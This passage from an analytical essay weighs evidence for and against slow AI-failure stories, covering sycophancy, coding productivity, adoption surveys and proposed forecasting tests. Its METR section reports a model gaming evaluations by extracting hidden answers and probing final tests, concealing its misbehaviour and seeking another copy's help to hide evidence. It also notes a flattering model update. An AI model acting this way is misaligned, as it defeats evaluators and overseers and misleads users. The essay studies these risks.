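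Before the release, the update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while but had no launch test for it, so it had to weigh the good results against the testers' unease, and it decided to release the update.

This is a small-scale example of the measured-goals story, and the decision to launch is the part that favours believers. Grue_Slinky expected people to drop a tool quickly where it fails, but OpenAI overruled the people responsible for spotting problems because they couldn't express what they had noticed as a score.

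The rollback a few days later supports the critics. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, had decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since promised to block a launch on testers' judgement even when the measurements look good. The lock-in that Christiano described on AXRP hadn't set in, because OpenAI still had the old model and nobody could stop it from switching back. Carl Shulman had predicted in the comments on *What failure looks like* that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. The rollback is a small example of such a reversal, although people did it themselves rather than using AI.

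The rollback is weaker evidence against Christiano's story than it seems, because he also expected people to cope for a while by repairing the proxies. Critics can fairly say that the repair was quick, but that was partly because the flattery was so blatant. If OpenAI had spread the same change over ten updates, testers comparing each version with the one before might have noticed nothing odd. Users might not have complained either, since people who talked to Claude gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

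### Seventeen times the code

If the measured-goals story is right, progress should be greatest where it is easiest to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested a similar claim with data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the programmer, and agents that work on a task alone.

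| What the researchers counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Requests to add changes to a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

The figure for releases leaves out the agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves. Programmers may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy, which would exaggerate its measured effect. As a check, Demirer and colleagues looked at programmers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features. Those programmers' activity rose briefly and then returned to normal, while the increases among AI users lasted at least 30 weeks.

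The pattern also appeared outside GitHub. Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps in Google's store didn't rise either.

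So a manager who judged programmers by lines of code would think AI had made them 17 times as productive, even though customers' use of their software might not have changed. Christiano's story depends on such a gap. But a proxy does damage only when people base decisions on it, and the study doesn't show that companies reward programmers for lines of code. Users ignored most of the extra apps, and the study doesn't show that anyone was worse off.

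It isn't clear that the extra apps were bad, either. Good new apps might go unnoticed because people have limited time and find software through the same few search rankings. Demirer and colleagues can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The result supports believers slightly if the apps were poor, but has little to do with proxies if they were just hard to find.

### Eleven hours or 270

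In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put code in its trial submissions to reveal what the final tests would check.

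| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The upper end of the last interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

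Both sides already knew about reward hacking, but this case is more telling for two reasons. First, Barnett and his co-authors expect developers to find and fix such problems as models improve, yet METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. Second, the proxy that failed was one that people use to judge how dangerous AI is. The measured-goals story predicts that people will struggle to repair their proxies as AI gets more capable, and here the testers could no longer tell what their test had measured.

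However, METR notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts also affects how often models cheat, so one high rate doesn't establish a trend. METR also caught the cheating, as a critic would have predicted, and relied instead on the long-term trend and OpenAI's results on other benchmarks, which led it to believe that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This approach is sensible as long as models don't cheat on the other benchmarks too.

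### Models that know what people mean

In 2019 many people who worried about AI imagined a robot that smashes a vase while fetching coffee because nobody had mentioned the vase. Shah thought that getting models to do what people mean was the advance most likely to fail. For everyday requests it has largely succeeded. If someone asks a chatbot for a dinner menu and mentions a guest with a nut allergy, the chatbot will usually leave nuts out of the pudding too, without being asked.

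Part of the reason is that developers have found ways to reward things that looked unmeasurable in 2019. OpenAI scores answers on correctness, helpfulness, safety and adherence to its written principles, as well as on whether users like them. These signals are still proxies, but they are much closer to what people want than click counts are. This is probably the strongest evidence against the measured-goals story as most of its first readers understood it.

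It is weaker evidence against the version Christiano defended in his replies, in which a system may understand what people want and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to that description than to the robot with the vase. A model that can find the hidden answer to a programming task can almost certainly work out that the task's author didn't want it to look there.

### Does cheating show influence-seeking?

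METR also reported behaviour closer to the influence-seeking story. The model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about incidents including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Someone who thinks training produces honest systems by default would not have predicted this.

But these incidents fit Christiano's story less well than they first appear to. A system that gains influence by behaving well would have little reason to risk getting caught cheating on a programming test. The simpler explanation is that training rewarded high scores, and the model learnt to get them and to avoid losing them. That makes it misaligned, but nothing METR published shows that it wanted influence, and METR mainly tested what the model could do rather than what it was trying to do. The record so far contains deception, which the story requires, but no clear case of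 a model deceiving people because it wanted influence.

METR found the open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because if OpenAI can catch cheating and concealment, it could probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learnt to avoid detection.

This reasoning is consistent as long as it treats open cheating as evidence about how well monitoring works, and not also as evidence of a hidden plan. A critic could still call it self-sealing, since it treats bad behaviour as reassuring and good behaviour as alarming. Developers hope to reduce misbehaviour, but from outside, a real improvement would look much the same as better concealment. METR says that ordinary tests before release can't tell the two apart, because that takes deep access to a company's internal systems.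 For now, a fall in recorded cheating is weak evidence either way.

### Loud failures and quiet ones

The July 2026 break-in by AI agents that OpenAI was testing was sudden and public, like the flattering update. Slow-failure stories seem to predict the opposite. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that if people failed, they would most likely first solve enough of the problem to avoid the most overt failures, such as AI tampering with sensors. He expected an AI heading toward such failures to leave hints that a weaker AI could recognise, so training would penalise it early.

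A model that extracts the answers to its own test is showing a minor version of a failure he expected developers to have trained out. His prediction therefore looks too optimistic about crude failures and perhaps too pessimistic about hidden ones, since people have seen so much of what went wrong. Critics can find some support in how visible the failures have been, but hardly any in the fact that crude ones still happen.

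The known cases are also a biased sample, because people find sudden failures much more easily than quiet ones. If a year had ten of each, people might discover nine of the sudden failures and only one of the quiet ones, even though the two kinds were equally common. If the same year had no quiet failures, people would still discover nine sudden ones, so only the quiet case would distinguish the two situations. The nearest thing to a known quiet failure so far may be the unexplained rise during 2025 in potentially distorting conversations with Claude, which researchers noticed only in retrospect.

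### How much work has AI taken over?

In the gradual disempowerment story, AI must replace most human work before institutions stop needing people. In early May, 19.8% of US firms with employees reported using AI, ranging from about 14% in retail to nearly 40% in the information sector, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By late October 2026, the share was 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

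Small changes in how a survey question is worded can change such figures a great deal. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function, so the 3.7% of September 2023 is a poor baseline for today's figure. The question changed again in October 2026, because a presidential order had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note giving the old name. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first results after the change, though nobody has shown that the new name caused this.

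Other surveys taken at about the same time give very different pictures. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, compares three from the end of 2025:

| What the survey counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Firms, each counting once | About 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their job | About 41% |
| Firms, weighted by how many people they employ | About 78% |

The first survey gives a landscaping company with ten staff the same weight as a bank with 40,000. The last counts all 40,000 of the bank's employees if one executive says it uses AI somewhere. Believers and critics can each pick a figure that suits them, but none of the three measures how many decisions people have stopped making.

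Measures of how deeply firms use AI are a closer test, and they favour the critics. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses a special Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. It also puts adoption at 32% when firms are weighted by employment, which shows how much the weighting matters. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

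These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption, which deserves some credit because many people expected AI to transform work much sooner. They have little bearing on the gradual disempowerment thesis, which doesn't date its first step. One figure does support believers in that thesis. A Federal Reserve (2026) note put adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, and in the last survey before the new wording it was 24.6%. At that pace the share would double in a little under two years. But firms that try AI for marketing and firms that let it make their decisions both count as users, so the share could double without people losing much control.

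On average, the executives predict that AI will cut employment at their firms by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If they are right, the first step of the thesis will barely have begun by 2029.

### The people in the way

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to work people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. They fitted a model in which each stage of software production needs both human effort and the output of the previous stage, and neither can easily replace the other. With their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if AI didn't help with the later stages.

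For now this supports the critics, because AI has advanced furthest in software and people still limit how much gets finished there. But that also gives companies a strong reason to remove the limit. A firm gains little from more code if its reviewers can't keep up, so most of the remaining gain lies in having AI do the reviewing. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for managers about the study, Eastwood suggests smaller teams and using AI to reduce the red tape around approvals. Eastwood also mentions retraining staff or hiring people for the later stages, which would keep humans in charge of them.

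Kulveit and colleagues would have predicted the first piece of advice, and most economists would have predicted the second. Demirer and colleagues already see the bottleneck moving. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, while newer agents also submit finished changes for review. A person still has to approve those changes, but the study can't show how carefully anyone reads them.

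## What observations would count against the stories?

Believers and critics can both cite much of the record since 2019 as support, partly because few of them said beforehand what they expected. To avoid having the same argument in 2035, each side would have to write down now which results would count against its view. This is easier if they split the slow-failure stories into steps, because a single step could turn out to be wrong as early as next year, before the whole story can be tested.

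The stories give no dates, so testing each link requires naming a level of AI use by which its sign should appear. One useful measure is the unreviewed share, the share of decisions on a task that take effect without a person examining them. An office can record this, and auditors can check it by sampling cases. A benefits office might reach an unreviewed share of 50% decades before the economy as a whole does. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, which payment records could show.

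All the thresholds below are proposals. Anyone who dislikes them can suggest others, as long as they do so before the results arrive.

| Link | What the story predicts | What "ordinary social problems" predicts | What would count against the story (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured results improve while unmeasured ones worsen | Independent checks get worse fastest where AI does most of the work | Checks and official figures diverge wherever targets are harsh, with or without AI | After five years, checks in offices that rely on AI are at most 2 points worse than in similar offices without it |
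| Corrections take longer | Equally serious faults take longer to fix as the unreviewed share rises | Repair time depends on money and politics | The third of organisations that use AI most take at most 10% longer than the third that use it least |
| People lose the ability to resume a task | Staff get worse each year, and practice doesn't restore their skills in time | Staff get rusty but recover | After five years, staff without the software regain 90% of their old speed and accuracy within three months |
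| Institutions respond less to citizens | Responses get worse where the need for workers falls most | Responses vary with governments and recessions | Where labour's share of income has fallen by 10 points, citizens win as many appeals as in similar countries |
| People can't reverse the change | Attempts fail despite money and majority support | Some succeed and some fail | At least 8 in 10 serious attempts succeed within two years |

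| Link | Data that exist | When the sign should appear (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured results worsen | Police figures and separate household surveys about crime | AI handles half of an office's cases |
| Corrections take longer | Fault logs, mostly private | The unreviewed share passes 25% |
| People lose the ability | Pilots' checks in flight simulators, and little else | The unreviewed share stays above 50% for three years |
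| Institutions respond less | Income and tax accounts, court records, scores of how democratic countries are | Labour's share of income falls by 10 points |
| People can't reverse the change | Contracts and news reports, which nobody has counted | The unreviewed share passes 50% across a whole sector |

### How each test could go wrong

Suppose hospitals aim to treat patients within 12 weeks. In hospitals where AI manages the waiting list, the official share treated on time rises from 70% to 90%, but the share measured by a patient survey falls from 70% to 62%. In similar hospitals without AI, the survey share falls from 70% to 69%. The hospitals with AI end up 7 points lower in the survey, as the story predicts. If their survey share had been 67% or higher, that would count against the story. The survey only works if the hospitals don't know which patients the researchers will ask.

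Researchers should time corrections from the first written report of a fault. If they count from when the organisation admits the fault, organisations that deny problems for years will seem to correct them quickly. Researchers should also note whether an older system was still available. OpenAI, for example, could quickly undo an update that made its model flatter users because it still had the old model.

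A single threshold may not suit organisations of every size, so researchers may need to set separate ones for a clinic and a hospital chain. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) describes a simulation of healthcare organisations that use AI agents without governance. One warning sign was the "orphan ratio", roughly the share of agents that nobody is responsible for. In the simulated medium-sized organisation, it predicted the next month's incidents moderately well, with a correlation of 0.60. In the large one, the correlation was about −0.5, because incidents levelled off while the ratio kept rising.

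The skills test separates the two sides clearly, because Sahoo's assumed rate of decline would leave staff far short of 90% after five years. Companies also have data on how much people depend on chatbots. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude that users had rated, and found that signs of reliance and dependency rose modestly up to November 2025. Signs that users were vulnerable rose fastest, and moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of interactions. Anthropic could repeat the measurement in 2030, though people who rate conversations aren't typical users.

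Researchers could test the link between citizens' work and the state's behaviour without waiting for AI. Many European countries ended or suspended conscription after the Cold War, so their governments needed young men less. If states serve people partly because they need them as soldiers, these governments should have become somewhat less responsive to young men than governments that kept conscription. Safe and wealthy countries were probably more likely to end it, so researchers would have to compare countries facing similar threats. Finding no difference would be only modest evidence against the thesis, since these states still needed the same men as workers and taxpayers.

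Attempts at reversal are the most direct test, but organisations that expect to fail may never try. Regular drills in working without the software would include them too. An attempt should count as a failure only if people still wanted the reversal after learning what it would involve. Fewer than 3 successes in 10 would support the story, and anything between 3 and 8 would be weak evidence either way. Even repeated failure would not prove lock-in, since *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failing to recover in a limited period doesn't show that recovery is impossible. But a single success would show that recovery is possible, at least at that level of reliance.

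### Questions that forecasters have already written

The most thorough published list comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about events that would change their minds about human extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They then asked eight "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, how much some of these events would change their estimates.

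One question is whether AI systems will cause "administrative disempowerment" by 2030. This means shutting people out on a large scale in any of five ways, such as stopping 5% of adults from voting in a national election in a liberal democracy or freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year. The superforecasters gave this a 16% chance. On average they said it would make extinction 13 times more likely, but that average comes almost entirely from one person, who would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven would barely change theirs on average. The experts would nearly double their estimate of extinction, from about 17%.

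The expert who suggested this event also required that society's response be inadequate. The final question omits that condition, so it tests whether AI causes harm but not whether people can correct it. Ordinary bureaucracies also come close to some of the thresholds. McCaslin and colleagues note that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over suspected financial crime. If each account belonged to a different person, the freezes affected more than 1% of the population, though they probably didn't last a whole year. The answer could therefore depend on whether people blame the software or the bank.

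Another question was about failing institutions, such as a dramatic rise in corruption in the United States or Europe. Neither group thought this would make AI extinction more likely. That fits the view that ordinary trouble is weak evidence, but we can learn little from it about slow failure in general. The forecasters were estimating the chance that fewer than 5,000 people would survive, which leaves out a rich society that has lost control of its future.

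A related draft question combines very capable AI with any one of several declines, including a net 2 million people moving from democratic to autocratic rule. One small country becoming autocratic could meet that condition, even if AI played no part. The suggestion closest to a slow decline was that friendships and faith in institutions would both fall below their 2023 levels, but it never became a finished question.

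The experts in the study said they would cut their estimate of the probability of extinction to about 0.6 times its present level if, by 2050, developers had not had to shut down a costly AI system for seeking power. People worried about AI rarely say how much good news would lower their estimates. The absence of such shutdowns would be some evidence against Christiano's influence-seeking story, though a system that hid its aims well would also avoid being shut down.

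Anyone can now forecast ten of the questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the public forecasting website Metaculus. People can also bet play money on Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment*. It showed a 34% chance, but hardly anyone had traded, so the figure is weak evidence.

Forecasters have tried to cover broader changes with groups of questions. Metaculus has an AI Diffusion Index of 21 questions about how quickly society will adopt AI by 2030. Its Democracy Threat Index has 153 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, including one on whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election. Readers can see every question and how it affects the total. The Democracy Threat Index could miss a country that holds fair elections but lets software decide everything afterwards.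 A similar index could track how well governments respond to citizens, with questions about appeals, waiting times and whether laws change when public opinion does.

Some important questions don't suit this format. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) has a category for general warning signs. *Long list of AI questions* labels some questions as impossible to resolve with reasonable effort, though it describes the boundary as fairly arbitrary.

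*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) links indicators to the points on which forecasters disagree, but warns against using them to trigger responses automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier. The thresholds in the tables are therefore better for deciding what to believe than for triggering a law.

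### Tests for the critics

Critics also need to say what would change their minds.

| Critics' claim | How it can become self-sealing | What would count against it (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| People will adapt | Every harm is an early problem, with no deadline for solving it | Fewer than half of the serious faults that official inquiries document by 2030 have a working remedy five years later |
| People will resist | A long quiet period and a sudden revolt both fit | The unreviewed share in public services doubles twice while most people want limits, and no lasting limit follows |
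| Nothing is new | Every harm from AI resembles an older one | Under equal pressure to meet targets, auditors catch less than half as large a share of planted errors where AI does the work |
| Developers will fix bad behaviour | Each new fault is simply the next one to fix | Cheating on comparable tests rises over three successive generations of models from one company |
| AI will spread slowly | "Normal" can describe any outcome | By 2032, more than half of large firms in three major industries let AI settle most decisions in a core function without review |

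Jedlička's claim about resistance needs a deadline as much as the slow-failure stories do. He allows for a long calm before any unrest, so a quiet decade wouldn't contradict him.

The claim that the stories describe nothing new is harder to test, because similarities to older problems are easy to find. Critics can make it testable by claiming that the old remedies still work about as well as before. If auditors catch 80% of planted errors in ordinary offices and 75% in offices that rely on AI, that claim holds. If they catch only 30% in the AI offices, the problem may still be an old one, but the remedy no longer works well.

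Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, say that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". They add that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it and a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic. This is consistent, because their thesis is about how slowly abilities turn into effects, but it means that news about AI's abilities alone can't count against it. The short version of their view of work in Narayanan's slides is also hard to contradict: "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

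*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, objects that Narayanan applies the word "normal" to a future in which AI does a large and growing share of human work. If that is normal, it is hard to imagine what would count as abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they mean only that the steps from an AI ability to its effects are slow. That claim is testable, since the steps could turn out to be fast.

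Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI and Its Consequences*, a list of dated predictions, includes one on whether AI will meaningfully outperform most trained human forecasters by the end of November 2026. But it compares AI with people working without AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They could therefore accept a "yes" without giving up their prediction. A fair contest would fix the winning margin in advance and let the teams use an agreed list of tools. If AI won by that margin, the result would count against their view of AI's abilities, but hardly affect their argument about slow adoption.

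To their credit, they have joined several efforts to agree on indicators with people who expect much faster change. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system that would show when agents had become capable enough to transform a particular field. They say this would put their claims about slow adoption under much greater strain.

### If the failure shows only when AI runs the economy

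If Shah is right that the measured-goals story applies only past his 90% threshold, an office with an unreviewed share of 50% could pass every test in the tables and the failure could still come later. People who believe the story may make that argument, but they should say which link will hold up to the threshold and why it will break beyond it.

Some organisations will have an unreviewed share of 90% long before the economy does, and researchers can study them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests measuring how often people detect a dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often they restore services after a disruption. Suppose an agency with an unreviewed share of 10% detects 90% of planted faults in time and stops 80% of those, or 72% overall. If an agency with a share of 50% stops 50% of all planted faults and one with a share of 90% stops 20%, the trend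 would be a serious warning. If all three stop about 70%, people who believe the stories would need a reason to expect a sudden collapse.

Such tests can still make society look safer than it is, because an organisation in trouble can get help from others. Suppose 100 offices each need 20 trained people to work without software, and an office that relies on AI keeps only 5. If ten offices rely on AI and it fails, they need 150 more people, and the other 90 offices can lend them about 8% of their staff. If all 100 rely on it, they have 500 of the 2,000 people they need, and no other office can lend them staff. Researchers could partly test this by making a whole region work without its software for a week, but they can't do the same with the whole world.

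People have to rely on argument for the remaining steps. No trial can show whether competition would stop every country from turning back, or whether AI systems that behave well while people can switch them off would still behave well once people can't. Bets can't settle these questions either. A believer and a critic can bet on next year's drill, but if people lost control permanently, the believer might be unable to collect the winnings.

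Forecasters can still make conditional predictions. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* describes questions about the world five years after artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people in most mental work. One question is what percentage of people will live in poverty. Nobody can check the answers yet, but forecasters have to state what they expect.

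*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes earlier tests of whether AI is a break with the past, such as whether simple trends stop predicting its performance. But a slow failure could happen while every trend stayed smooth, so smooth trends wouldn't show that the critics are right.

Near-term evidence may also change few minds. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who disagreed about the danger looked for questions that would settle their dispute by 2030. The typical pair differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, close that gap by only about 1.2 points. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time. If so, people who agree about everything that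 happens before 2030 could still expect opposite outcomes in 2060.

Arguments can be better or worse even when nobody can test them. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says that writing out a scenario in detail sometimes exposes plot holes its author can't fix, and sometimes makes a dismissed idea look plausible. Roger asked Kulveit's co-author for much the same thing. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he conceded. A slow-failure scenario depends mainly on how companies, voters and governments react, which is the kind of prediction he mostly got wrong.
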